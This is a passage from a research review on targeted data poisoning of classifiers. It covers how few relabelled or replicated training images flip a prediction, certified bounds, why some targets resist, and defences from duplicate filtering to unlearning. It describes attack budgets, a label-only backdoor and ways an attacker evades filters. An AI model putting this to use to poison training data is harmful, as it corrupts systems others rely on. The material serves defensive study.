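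Ilyas and colleagues also point out that a prediction can withstand the removal of training images and still be easy to flip by relabelling them. If hundreds of similar images support the correct label, removing any few of them won't change the prediction, but a consistent set of wrong labels can still affect it strongly.

### Smaller sets in text classification

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found similar ratios outside image classification. They studied logistic regression on four collections of text and one table of loan records. Their algorithm uses influence functions to estimate how much relabelling each training example would change the predicted probability. It then sorts the examples by this estimate and adds up the effects until the prediction should flip. These are the average set sizes on clean data, with the better of two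 algorithms for removal:

| Dataset | Training examples | Relabelled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 21,120 | 67 | 440 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 |

According to the paper's abstract, relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points can always flip a prediction, but the detailed results are weaker. Depending on the dataset and how the text was represented, the algorithm found a set of points to relabel for 61–100% of test examples. When Yang and colleagues relabelled these sets and retrained, the prediction flipped for only 39–87% of test examples, even though influence functions work best with models like logistic regression.

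They also tested training sets that already contained random wrong labels. As the share of wrong labels rose from 0 to 30%, the number of further changes needed to flip a prediction fell clearly, while accuracy hardly changed. If image classifiers behave the same way, accidental errors in a dataset make deliberate ones more effective, and measuring accuracy in the ordinary way would not reveal this.

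### Both bounds for linear classifiers

A linear classifier separates two categories with a flat boundary. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) look for the fewest training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and misclassifies the target. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently for every dataset. They therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound on the number, which is possible because linear classifiers are so simple.

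For the upper bound, they add copies of the target with the wrong label, one more than there are training examples, and train a linear classifier. If it gives the target that wrong label, they count the original training examples it misclassifies. Changing those examples' labels to its predictions would make the classifier fit every original example, so the count is an upper bound. They train ten such classifiers and keep the lowest count.

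The lower bound comes from dividing the training set into parts small enough for an exact calculation, finding the minimum number of label changes for each part, and adding up the results. The sum cannot exceed the true minimum for the whole set, because a classifier that gives the target the wrong label must make at least that part's minimum number of errors in every part.

Three of their 15 datasets come from images or handwriting. The first two describe each character with 16 numbers, and the third uses all 784 pixels:

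| Dataset | Training examples | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Chance of a flip after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 or 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Letters, D or O | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38.2 | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST, pullover or shirt | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |

For one handwritten 0, changing two labels was enough for some linear classifier to fit the training set and classify the target as a 4. But training won't necessarily produce such a classifier. When the researchers changed the labels behind the upper bound for digits and trained a new classifier, it gave the target the intended label only 17% of the time (last column).

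When two categories overlap, as pullovers and shirts do, the upper bound may be too high. The figure of 1,390 includes every training image that the classifier gets wrong, and many of those errors may be unrelated to the target. An attacker could succeed with fewer changes because a trained classifier does not have to fit every label.

The lower bound for Fashion-MNIST is close to zero because each part contains so few images. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues list between 20 and 1,000 parts, which would leave at most 540 images in each. A linear classifier with 784 inputs can usually fit any labels on that few images, including a wrong label for the target, so the minimum for each part is nearly always zero.

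### Certificates from counting votes

Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained much larger lower bounds in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by changing the classifier. They divide the training set into parts that share no images, train a separate classifier on each part, and predict the label with the most votes. They assign images to parts by sorting them on their pixel values, so changing a label does not move an image to another part. Each changed label therefore affects only one classifier and changes at most one vote.

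Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a photograph of a cat, with 600 votes for "cat", 250 for "dog" and 150 for other labels. At worst, each changed training label moves one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead of 350 by two. After 175 changes, "cat" and "dog" could be tied at 425 votes each. Ties go to the category listed first, here "cat", so the prediction would stand, but a 176th change could flip it. The prediction is therefore certified to withstand any 175 label changes.

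The same argument limits how far the vote share, a rough counterpart of the correct-label probability, can fall. With 1,000 classifiers, 100 changed labels can lower the share of votes for "cat" by at most 10 percentage points. A certified prediction can still lose many votes, since 175 changes could take "cat" from 60% of the votes to 42.5%.

The largest possible certificate is half the number of classifiers, which favours many small parts. But with 1,000 parts, each classifier has only 50 labelled CIFAR-10 images to learn from, or about five per category. Levine and Feizi solved this by first training a network on all the images without their labels. Wrong labels cannot affect that stage. Each of the 1,000 classifiers then only has to learn a linear rule on the network's features. They used a similar approach for traffic signs (GTSRB) and MNIST:

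| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy | Label changes certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| GTSRB | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |

In the first two rows, the certificates are at or just below the maximum, so the number of classifiers limits them. With 1,000 classifiers, half of the CIFAR-10 test images keep their correct prediction even if an attacker changes any 392 training labels, or 0.8% of the total. An earlier method, which averages a linear classifier's predictions over random label changes, reached 175 labels.

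These certificates apply only if the attacker changes nothing but labels, so they do not cover added replicas. An attacker who can add or remove images can corrupt features learned from the whole training set, so each network has to learn from its own part alone. The largest number of changes certified for half of the CIFAR-10 test images then falls to nine additions or removals, and accuracy falls to 70.2%.

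### Exact certificates

Counting votes assumes that a single changed label can always change a classifier's vote. This is often far too pessimistic. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changes each classifier can actually withstand. Their method can also certify a single network, without any voting. It rests on three assumptions:

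- The network is infinitely wide. Training it then gives the same result as a kernel method, which predicts labels from the similarities between images. The similarity here is the neural tangent kernel from the one-step formula.
- The training settings cap the weight of each training image so tightly that every image reaches the cap, whatever the labels are.
- The attacker changes only labels, and the features come from a network trained without labels.

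Under these assumptions, the score for each category is the sum of the target's similarities to the training images with that label. Suppose there are 5,000 cat images, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the target, and 5,000 dog images, each with a similarity of 0.6. The cat score is 4,000 and the dog score is 3,000. Relabelling one cat image as a dog lowers the cat score by 0.8 and raises the dog score by 0.8, which reduces the lead of 1,000 by 1.6. After 625 changes the scores are equal, and the 626th flips the prediction to dog.

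Real similarities vary, so the method ranks the possible label changes by how much each reduces the lead, then makes them in order, largest first, until the lead is gone. This gives the exact minimum number of changes, so the upper and lower bounds are equal. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples, while this one works on all of CIFAR-10.

For some CIFAR-10 test images, a single model of this kind withstands up to 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the training set. Voting with 1,000 classifiers can't certify more than 500 changes. However, the CIFAR-10 model has one hidden layer and no activation function, so its output is a linear function of the features. It is much closer to the linear classifiers in Levine and Feizi's method than to a deep network trained from scratch. The kernel method also only approximates the output of a real network, which has finite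 width, though the difference shrinks as the width grows.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also applied the calculation to groups of voting classifiers. Suppose ten classifiers vote on a target, with seven votes for "cat" and three for "dog". Counting votes alone certifies the prediction against only two label changes. If the calculation shows that changing any "cat" vote takes at least 30 wrong labels in that classifier's part of the training data, the attacker needs at least 90 wrong labels to change three votes, and the certificate rises to 89.

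With this method, a few large parts can do better than many small ones. On CIFAR-10, ten classifiers withstood 219 label changes for the median test image, compared with 173 for 1,000 classifiers of the same type. On MNIST, 12 classifiers withstood 356 and 1,200 withstood 82. These results used strong regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier fits individual labels. With weak regularisation, more parts helped at first. The medians cover only correctly classified images, unlike those of Levine and Feizi. Even so, 219 is below their 392, so the main gain for the typical CIFAR-10 image is that a strong certificate needs far fewer classifiers.

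### The gap that remains for images

The 392 label changes that cannot flip half of the predictions in Levine and Feizi's method are more than ten times the 35 that flip half of them in the networks of Ilyas and colleagues. Both results can be true because they concern different classifiers:

| Classifier | Changes shown to be enough | Changes proved not to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-layer network trained from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 35 (median) | No useful certificate |
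| 1,000 voting classifiers on fixed features, CIFAR-10 | No attack tested | 392 (median) |
| Linear classifier, Fashion-MNIST | 1,390 (average) | About 0 (average) |
| Infinitely wide network on fixed features | Exact number known for each image | Exact number known for each image |

As explained earlier, a classifier on fixed features is less able to treat individual images as exceptions, which helps it withstand a few dozen wrong labels. The lethal dose conjecture also suggests this resistance, since it holds that a classifier can tolerate more poison when it needs fewer samples to learn the target's label. With fixed features, 50 labels are enough for 75.8% accuracy, so the limit for a typical image would be around 50,000/50, or 1,000 wrong labels, give or take a constant factor. The certified 392 is of the same order.

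For the ordinary network, the smallest number of wrong labels that can flip the prediction for a typical CIFAR-10 image is between 1 and about 35, and no proof raises the lower bound above 1. One existing certification method does apply to finite-width networks. It tracks the range of values each weight could take under any allowed set of label changes. According to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, these ranges become so wide after a few training steps that the certificates are worthless, especially with more than two categories.

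## Why are some target images harder to shift than others?

The same amount of poison can flip the prediction for one airplane image nearly every time and for another hardly ever. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Not All Samples Are Equal* and looked for ways to predict it. The "poisoning distance" mentioned earlier also comes from their study. They used clean-label poison, so only some of their results are likely to hold for mislabelled images.

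### Nine hundred attacks on airplanes

Xu and colleagues tried to make a network misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images of airplanes as each of the nine other categories, which gives 900 cases. In each case they altered 1% of the training images using the gradient-matching method of Geiping and colleagues. They ran eight trials with different starting weights and counted a success only when the network chose the intended wrong label.

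The attack's average success rate was 78.94%, but it succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of cases and in at most three for 17.44%. Chance alone can't explain this spread. If every case had the same 78.94% chance of success in each trial, about 15% of cases would have succeeded all eight times and about 1% three times or fewer.

The clean-label attack in *MetaPoison* (2020) also had very different success rates on 20 airplane images, although the poison samples were always altered frog images. Success depended more on the specific image than on the pair of categories. The result also depends on the training run. Another test used altered dog images as the poison and one bird image as the target, and trained 72 networks at each of three poison levels. Without poison, the score for "dog" ended about 12 points below the highest other score, and with 5% poison it ended about 6 points above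 it. With 0.5% poison, the gap was close to zero, so the same poison flipped the prediction in some networks and not in others.

### Three measures that need no attack

Xu and colleagues propose three measures of difficulty, all calculated from clean training. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the proportion of correct predictions for the target over the whole course of training. Several networks train from different starting weights, and each classifies the target after every pass through the data:

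EPA = correct predictions / (number of networks × number of passes)

If ten networks make 40 passes each and classify the target correctly 300 times in total, the target's EPA is 0.75. An image that networks learn early and keep classifying correctly has an EPA close to 1.

The poisoning distance δ is the size of the smallest single gradient step, taken on the loss for the target paired with a chosen wrong label, that makes a clean network give the target that label. If the network gives the correct label a high probability, the simplified one-step formula implies that a step of size η shrinks the correct label's score lead over the wrong one by about 2ηκ, where κ is the target's tangent-kernel similarity to itself. So δ is roughly the lead divided by 2κ. A lead of 8 with a κ of 40 gives a δ of 0.1, while a lead of 12 with a κ of 80 gives 0.075. A target with a larger lead can therefore be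 easier to flip if its scores change more for the same step.

The budget bound τ applies the threshold of Lu and colleagues to the weights that this step produces. For ten categories it is

τ = (w · g) / 1.10, or zero if that is negative

Here w is the set of weights after the step, and g is the average gradient of the clean data's loss at those weights. The bound applies only to those exact weights, so a smaller poison share can still flip the prediction. For most category pairs that Xu and colleagues list, the average τ is above 0.07%. Relabelling that share of the images was enough for half the targets in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues.

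### Results for easy and hard targets

In each CIFAR-10 category, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, using every wrong label. The attacks succeeded in 47.28% of trials on high-EPA airplanes and 93.83% on low-EPA ones. Among cars, an image with an EPA of 0.9988 flipped in 22% of trials, one with 0.6775 in 90%, and one with 0.0275 in 99%.

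The last figure is weak evidence about the effect of poisoning, because clean networks nearly always misclassified that car anyway. For a later analysis, Xu and colleagues excluded 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label because the clean model already gave that label, but they mention no such exclusion here. If all 1,135 involved low-EPA images, they would make up about a quarter of that group. This would not explain the gap for airplanes, because even if a quarter of the low-EPA attacks needed no poison, the rest must have succeeded about 92% of the time.

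EPA also predicted difficulty in a second type of network but failed to predict it on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories with 500 training images each. The table gives success rates for one wrong label on each dataset. Bullseye polytope is a later version of the convex polytope attack, designed to put the target at the centre of the poison samples' features.

| Network and attack | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
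|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13, gradient matching | 21.9% | 78.1% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-13, bullseye polytope | 0% | 0% | 65.6% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16, gradient matching | 65.6% | 84.4% | 25.0% |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-16, bullseye polytope | 71.9% | 62.5% | 34.4% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to underfitting, which makes predictions during training too erratic to be informative. The number of categories may also contribute. A network that often misclassifies an image can assign any of 199 wrong labels, and may rarely assign the one the attacker wants.

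Even on CIFAR-10, EPA separates extreme cases much better than ordinary ones. For 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with attack success was −0.144 for gradient matching, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in success, and −0.511 for bullseye polytope, which accounts for about 26%.

The correct-label probability at the end of clean training was no substitute for EPA in predicting how hard an image was to shift. With "bird" as the wrong label, Xu and colleagues compared high-EPA airplane images with a lower-EPA group that the network still classified very confidently. The average correct-label probability was 0.9985 in the high-EPA group and 0.9999 in the lower-EPA group, but the attack succeeded in 46.8% of trials on the high-EPA group and 90.5% on the lower-EPA group.

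More poison raised the success rate, but only up to a point. When Xu and colleagues cut the poison share from 1% to 0.1%, the success rate fell from 96% to 26% on high-EPA dogs and from 99% to 66% on low-EPA dogs. In another test, raising the share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on ten high-EPA targets only from 64% to 73%. They conclude that how hard a target is to shift depends largely on the target itself.

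Nearly all these results count flips. For networks with frozen features, Xu and colleagues also measured the average fall in the correct-label probability, using only targets that clean networks classified correctly at the end of training:

| Targets | Attack | Success rate | Fall in correct-label probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | Feature collision | 1.2% | 0.048 |
| Low EPA | Feature collision | 28.4% | 0.198 |
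| High EPA | Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 0.503 |
| Low EPA | Bullseye polytope | 94.7% | 0.750 |

### The choice of wrong label

EPA is the same whatever wrong label the attacker wants, but success is not. For each true category, Xu and colleagues compared the wrong labels with the lowest and highest success rates. These are five of the ten categories:

| True category | Lowest success | δ for that label | Highest success | δ for that label |
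|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 57% | 0.119 | 74% | 0.105 |
| Bird | 60% | 0.114 | 84% | 0.097 |
| Ship | 67% | 0.119 | 93% | 0.085 |
| Horse | 69% | 0.106 | 87% | 0.137 |
| Cat | 92% | 0.093 | 99% | 0.095 |

The poisoning distance was smaller for the easier label in eight of the ten categories, with cats and horses as the exceptions. The budget bound also ranked the two labels correctly in eight categories, all except dogs and horses. These are averages, and in nearly every category δ varied more between images than between the two labels, so δ is a rough guide for any one target.

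### Which conclusions carry over to wrong labels?

The poisoning distance should apply to mislabelled replicas at least as well as to clean-label poison, because its gradient comes from the target paired with a wrong label, which is what a replica adds to training. The budget bound also holds for any kind of poison, because its proof does not restrict the poison samples' images or labels. But Xu and colleagues did not test either measure, or EPA, on mislabelled samples.

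Their conclusion that some targets resist even a lot of poison probably does not apply to replicas. A clean-label attack can fail because small changes to other images do not imitate the target's gradient well enough, and adding more such images may not help. A replica does not have to imitate that gradient, and the mixture formula implies that enough replicas will overcome any amount of clean data.

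*Chameleon* provides direct evidence that targets still differ when the poison consists of replicas. The researchers added the same number of mislabelled replicas for a car and a ship from CIFAR-10, and the correct-label probabilities of the two images responded very differently. They therefore chose the number of replicas separately for each target. Their attack then identified 22.9% of members at a 1% error rate, compared with 8.1% for the best fixed number.

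Targets needed an average of 1.4 replicas, and no CIFAR-10 target needed more than four. In the earlier formula s/(s+k), k is the number of replicas and s is the support from other clean images, measured in correctly labelled copies of the target. If one replica is enough to lower the correct label's probability to 0.15, s is at most 0.18, whereas a target that needs four has an s between 0.53 and 0.71. A roughly threefold difference in clean support could therefore be enough to raise the number of replicas needed from one to four.

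The differences also seem to shrink as replicas accumulate, as they did for the five images that Tramèr and colleagues plotted.

### What could make a target resist?

One possible explanation is the clean margin, since a target whose correct label is only just ahead should flip with few wrong labels. By the mixture formula, a target with clean probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 flips at a local poison ratio of 0.2, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 flips at 0.98. But the margin should hardly matter among targets that the classifier already labels with high confidence. Raising the clean probability from 0.9985 to 0.9999 increases the required ratio only from 0.997 to 0.9998. This may be why final confidence was a poor guide.

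Relabelling tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence only partly explains how hard a prediction is to shift. In their hate-speech data, predictions with higher confidence tended to need more label changes to flip, but some very confident ones flipped after only a few. The correlation was much stronger in some of their other datasets. These tests used text and loan records, so they are only indirect evidence about images.

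Two targets with the same clean probability could differ in how hard they are to shift because they have different numbers of similar clean training images. If one has 20 and the other has 200, both can have a clean probability of 0.99, but the mixture formula predicts that flipping the second takes ten times as many wrong labels. The number of similar images could also explain why EPA works, since networks tend to learn an image early when many others resemble it. Xu and colleagues did not count similar training images, so their results do not test this.

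A related prediction, from the lethal dose conjecture, is that targets that are easier to learn can withstand more poison. Wang and colleagues note that handwritten 1s are usually easier to learn than 6s, 8s and 9s, so they do not expect these digits to be equally vulnerable.

If images close to another category are easier to shift, the choice of wrong label should matter. In Xu and colleagues' tests with frozen features, the clean network gave the intended wrong label an average probability of 14.2% when feature collision succeeded and 1.2% when it failed. For bullseye polytope, the figures were 4.3% and 0.1%. With mislabelled samples, closeness should affect flips but matter much less for the correct label's probability, which the mixture formula puts at q/(1+r) whichever wrong label is chosen.

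These explanations are hard to separate because an ambiguous image often has a small margin, few similar images in its own category, and many in another.

### Why an average success rate can mislead

An attacker usually has a particular target in mind and cannot swap it for an easier one. The attack succeeded 79% of the time on average, but for about one in six airplanes it worked in at most three of eight trials. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing attacks on the images with the highest EPA, which are the hardest to attack.

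A defender who looks only at the average success rate could miss the most vulnerable images. If a defence blocked every attack except those that had succeeded in all eight trials, the average would fall by 20 percentage points, to 58.67%, but 528 of the 900 cases would be as vulnerable as before.

Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders prioritize images with low EPA. For images without a known label, they replace EPA with the share of predictions during training that went to the most frequently predicted label. But these scores can miss many vulnerable images. The 100 airplanes were chosen only because they came first in the test set, yet most attacks on them succeeded every time.

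## Which countermeasures reduce the effect, and at what cost?

Most countermeasures either find and remove wrong labels, which lowers the local poison ratio, or limit how much any one label can change the network. They work best when correct labels outnumber wrong ones near the target, but an attacker who chooses a specific target tries to reverse that balance.

### Removing duplicates with conflicting labels

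Replicas are exact copies of one image, so they should be the easiest poison to find. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to hide theirs, and a search for identical images would have found them. The outcome then depends on which copies the defender deletes.

Suppose the training set contains the correctly labelled ship image and 16 copies with the same wrong label. Deleting all 17 removes both the original and the poison, and networks trained without either gave "ship" a probability of at least 99.98%. Keeping one copy with the most common label would be a mistake, because the wrong label outnumbers the correct one 16 to 1, so this would keep a mislabelled copy and delete the correctly labelled original.

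If the original is not in the training set, the replicas all have the same label, so a search for conflicting labels finds nothing. An ordinary duplicate filter would reduce the 16 copies to one, but one may be enough, since the CIFAR-10 targets in *Chameleon* needed only 1.4 replicas on average. An attacker could also change a few pixels in each copy to evade the filter. Looser matching would catch those copies, along with many harmless near-duplicates. Neither study tested a duplicate filter, so these points are inferred from their other results.

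### Comparing each label with similar images

An image of a cat labelled "dog" usually has other cat images as its nearest neighbours, so a defender can look for images whose labels differ from their neighbours' labels. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proposed finding and relabelling suspicious samples, and tested this on linear classifiers with three datasets.

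Dey and Islam (2026) ran a much more detailed test in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*. They used FLIP, an attack that installs a backdoor by changing only labels, to relabel 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A 32-layer network trained on the altered dataset classified 99.7% of test trucks as deer when they had a faint wave pattern added.

Dey and Islam scored each training image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours that had a different label. They then changed only the network that supplied the features. The table shows how often a wrong label scored higher than a correct one when the attack was meant to turn dogs into cats (guessing would give 0.5):

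| Source of the features | Wrong label scores higher |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| The same kind of network as in the first row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The first network had learned the wrong labels, so its features placed the mislabelled dog images among the cat images. The third row is included only for comparison, since a defender with clean labels would not need to check them.

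Dey and Islam's best method compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every category. They deleted the most suspicious images and retrained. SPECTRE, an earlier defence, searches the features of the poisoned network instead:

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
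| | Category averages | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| | Category averages | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Dogs were harder to protect because some of them look like cats. Dey and Islam counted 265 training dogs that would have at least half of their neighbours on their side if someone relabelled them "cat". No truck could pass as a deer in this way. (Even a network trained on clean labels mistook 6.1% of the altered dogs for cats.)

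Confident Learning, the method behind the CleanLab tool, looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predicted probabilities. For the dogs, it ranked wrong labels as more suspect than correct ones slightly more often than the category averages did (0.959 against 0.951). But when each method deleted the same number of images, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the category averages. The ranking score covers the whole list of images, but only those at the top are deleted.

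Deleting the images with the highest loss requires even fewer resources but is far less precise. To catch 90% of the wrong labels, this filter would also have deleted 14,382 correctly labelled images in the truck attack and 29,393 in the dog attack, compared with 69 and 2,082 for the filter based on category averages.

Calculating the DINOv2 features took about 8% as long as training the classifier once. SPECTRE roughly doubles the training time, because the defender has to train a poisoned network before searching it.

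These checks don't rely on the trigger, so they should also find other kinds of mislabelled image. The success rates in the table are for the backdoor, however, and don't show how much the correct-label probability would recover for an unaltered target. DINOv2 already recognises CIFAR-10's categories well, and Dey and Islam did not test images unlike its training images, such as medical scans.

Replicas could defeat the neighbour check. If there are 16, each has the other 15 among its 20 nearest neighbours, so at most five of the 20 have a different label. The correctly labelled original has 16 neighbours with a different label. A rule that deletes images whose labels differ from those of more than half their neighbours would therefore delete the original and keep every replica. Removing duplicates first would avoid this. Comparing images with category averages would too, because 16 copies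 among thousands of images barely change an average.

An attacker who knows which check the defender uses can avoid it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose wrong labels that scored low on the category-average check, that check found only 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5%.

### Stopping early

Networks usually learn wrong labels late in training, so stopping early can prevent much of the damage, as in the earlier MNIST experiments. The defender doesn't need to know anything about the attack to do this. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) found that stopping earlier than usual also gave text classifiers moderate protection against a targeted attack, with some loss of accuracy.

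Early stopping probably helps less against replicas than against scattered errors. Sixteen copies push the network towards the same wrong label 16 times in each pass through the data, so it may learn that label much sooner than it would learn a single error. Early stopping also relies on the network learning correct labels first. To protect the target, those labels must come from images similar to it, and in the ship experiment such images had little effect.

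### Noise-tolerant losses

Another approach is to replace cross-entropy with a loss that wrong labels affect less. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) calls a loss robust to label noise if training with wrong labels gives the same error rate as training without them. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, does not meet this definition even when the label errors are uniformly random.

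Mean absolute error shows what such a loss can and cannot do. Up to a constant factor, the loss on an example is 1 minus the probability of its recorded label. Suppose a fraction π of the labels at one input are correct, there are two categories, and the network gives the correct label a probability p. The average loss is

π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p = π + p(1 − 2π)

This is a straight line in p. If π is above one half, the loss is lowest at p = 1, and if π is below one half, it is lowest at p = 0. With a clean probability of 0.99, the two losses therefore lead to very different results:

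| Local poison ratio r | Cross-entropy | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Training with mean absolute error as the loss keeps the correct label's probability from gradually falling while wrong labels are in the minority, but makes it fall to zero once they are in the majority. It would protect a target from scattered errors but not from 16 mislabelled copies of one image.

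Mean absolute error also makes training harder. The slope of this loss with respect to the recorded label's logit has magnitude p(1 − p), where p is now the probability of the recorded label. If p is 0.01, the slope is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for cross-entropy. The network therefore learns little from labels to which it assigns low probability, including correct labels on difficult images. This may be why mean absolute error did so badly with only 10% wrong labels in the medical-image test described earlier.

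*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) states that methods designed for random label errors may not withstand wrong labels chosen to exploit the training method. Its own classifier has certified robustness to flipped labels, but this lowers accuracy from 99.1% to 94.5% on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s.

### Capping each example's loss

In the test mentioned earlier, Tramèr and colleagues capped each training example's loss at 1. This made membership harder to infer, but the true label's probability was still very low.

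The balance formula suggests that the cap can lower the correct label's probability further when the target's correctly labelled original is in the training set. The cap weakens examples whose labels the network currently gives a low probability, and once the network has learned the replicas, the original is one of them. With 16 replicas and one original, ordinary training balances when the correct label has a probability of 5.9%. At that point the original has a loss of 2.8, so scaling the loss down to 1 cuts the original's effect to about a third. Each replica has a loss of only 0.06 and keeps its full effect. With the cap, training balances when the correct label's probability is about 1.5%.

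A much tighter cap of 0.001 made ordinary membership inference little better than guessing, but lowered the models' accuracy from 91% to 87%. Poisoning again made membership easier to detect, by up to three times. Tramèr and colleagues did not report the target's probability with this cap.

### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can change the results of training. At each step, the usual method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise before changing the weights (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*).

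The guarantee means that adding or removing one training example can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times its original value, plus a very small δ. Smaller values of ε give stronger protection. The same limit applies to the average probability that the trained models assign to a target's wrong labels. With k poison samples, the factor becomes e^(kε).

Suppose private models trained on clean data give a target's correct label an average probability of 0.99. Ignoring δ, the guarantee implies these lower limits after poisoning:

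| Poison samples | Lowest possible average, ε = 1 | Lowest possible average, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.973 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.926 | Practically 0 |
| 4 | 0.454 | Practically 0 |
| 16 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

The guarantee is therefore strong against one or two replicas at ε = 1, but it puts almost no limit on the fall in probability from 16 replicas at ε = 1, or from one at ε = 8. It describes the worst case, and the actual fall could be much smaller.

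In *Chameleon*, private training made membership inference ineffective but greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy. Without a privacy limit, the networks were 84.3% accurate and the attack identified 22.6% of members at a 1% error rate. A very loose limit, ε = 100, reduced that share to 6.1%. At ε = 4 the attack identified no members, but accuracy was only 49.4%. The test did not measure how much of the targets' correct-label probability remained.

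Private training has since become more accurate. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 accuracies of 64.4% at ε = 1 and 72.8% at ε = 8 for networks trained from scratch, compared with 55.2% and 68.5% for the standard method. All of these are still far below the roughly 95% that ordinary networks reach.

Starting from a network pretrained on other images recovers most of the lost accuracy. *Private Training & Data Generation by Clustering Embeddings* (2025) reached 97.0% at ε = 8, although the table above shows that this setting guarantees little. The guarantee also does not cover poisoned pretraining data. Mokhtari and colleagues question whether results on CIFAR-10 apply to medical images, which look very different from the photographs normally used for pretraining.

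Some differentially private training methods protect the images but treat the labels as public, so their guarantee does not limit the effect of a wrong label. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, which reached 83.0% accuracy at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4 without pretraining.

### Tracing a suspicious prediction

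After training, a defender can take a prediction that looks wrong and search for the training examples that caused it. Hammoudeh and Lowd do this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) by comparing the gradient for the suspicious input with the gradient for every training example at several points in training.

Earlier methods such as TracIn tend to miss poison samples that the network has already learned, because those samples have small losses and gradients by then. Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for this by dividing each gradient by its length. They then delete the examples with unusually high influence on the suspicious prediction, retrain, and repeat until the prediction changes.

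The defence was tested against the convex polytope attack, a clean-label method, using 50 altered images among 25,000 from CIFAR-10. The attack had originally succeeded in 77.9% of trials. The defence deleted 65.1% of the poison samples and only 0.02% of the clean images, about five, without changing accuracy. An older defence, which compares each image's label with those of its neighbours, had deleted 4.3% of the clean images.

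The attack's success rate necessarily fell to zero, because the procedure continues until the target no longer gets the attacker's label. The correct label's probability could still be well below its original level when the procedure stops. In this test, about a third of the poison remained.

The method can also identify likely targets by searching for test images with an unusual number of highly influential training examples. In the polytope test, the real target ranked first about three times out of four. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the search may fail if there are very few poison samples, if they make up a large share of the data (such as 10%), or if they are no more influential than clean examples. The search could therefore miss a target that needs only one or two replicas.

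A fall in probability is even harder to trace when the predicted label doesn't change, because the method measures influence on that label. If the network still classifies the target as a cat, the most influential examples will mostly be correctly labelled cats, and the "dog" labels that lowered the probability of "cat" will not stand out.

### Removing the influence of known poison

Once a defender knows which samples are poison, the simplest remedy is to delete them and retrain from scratch. Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result with less computation by adjusting the trained network.

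*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 wrong labels. All the methods were given the full list of poison samples, but their results varied widely. One method, PGU, lost test accuracy when the number of samples to unlearn rose from 2,500 to 5,000. A method that pushes many of the network's weights towards zero achieved the best balance between keeping accuracy and removing the poison's effect.

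However, in tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues on several attacks and types of model, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the effects of poisoning, even when every sample to be unlearned was poisoned. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", summarises this work.

Defenders also rarely have a complete list of the bad samples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse quickly when the defender has identified less than 80% of them. Even full retraining then only partly solves the problem, because the samples the defender missed are still in the training set.

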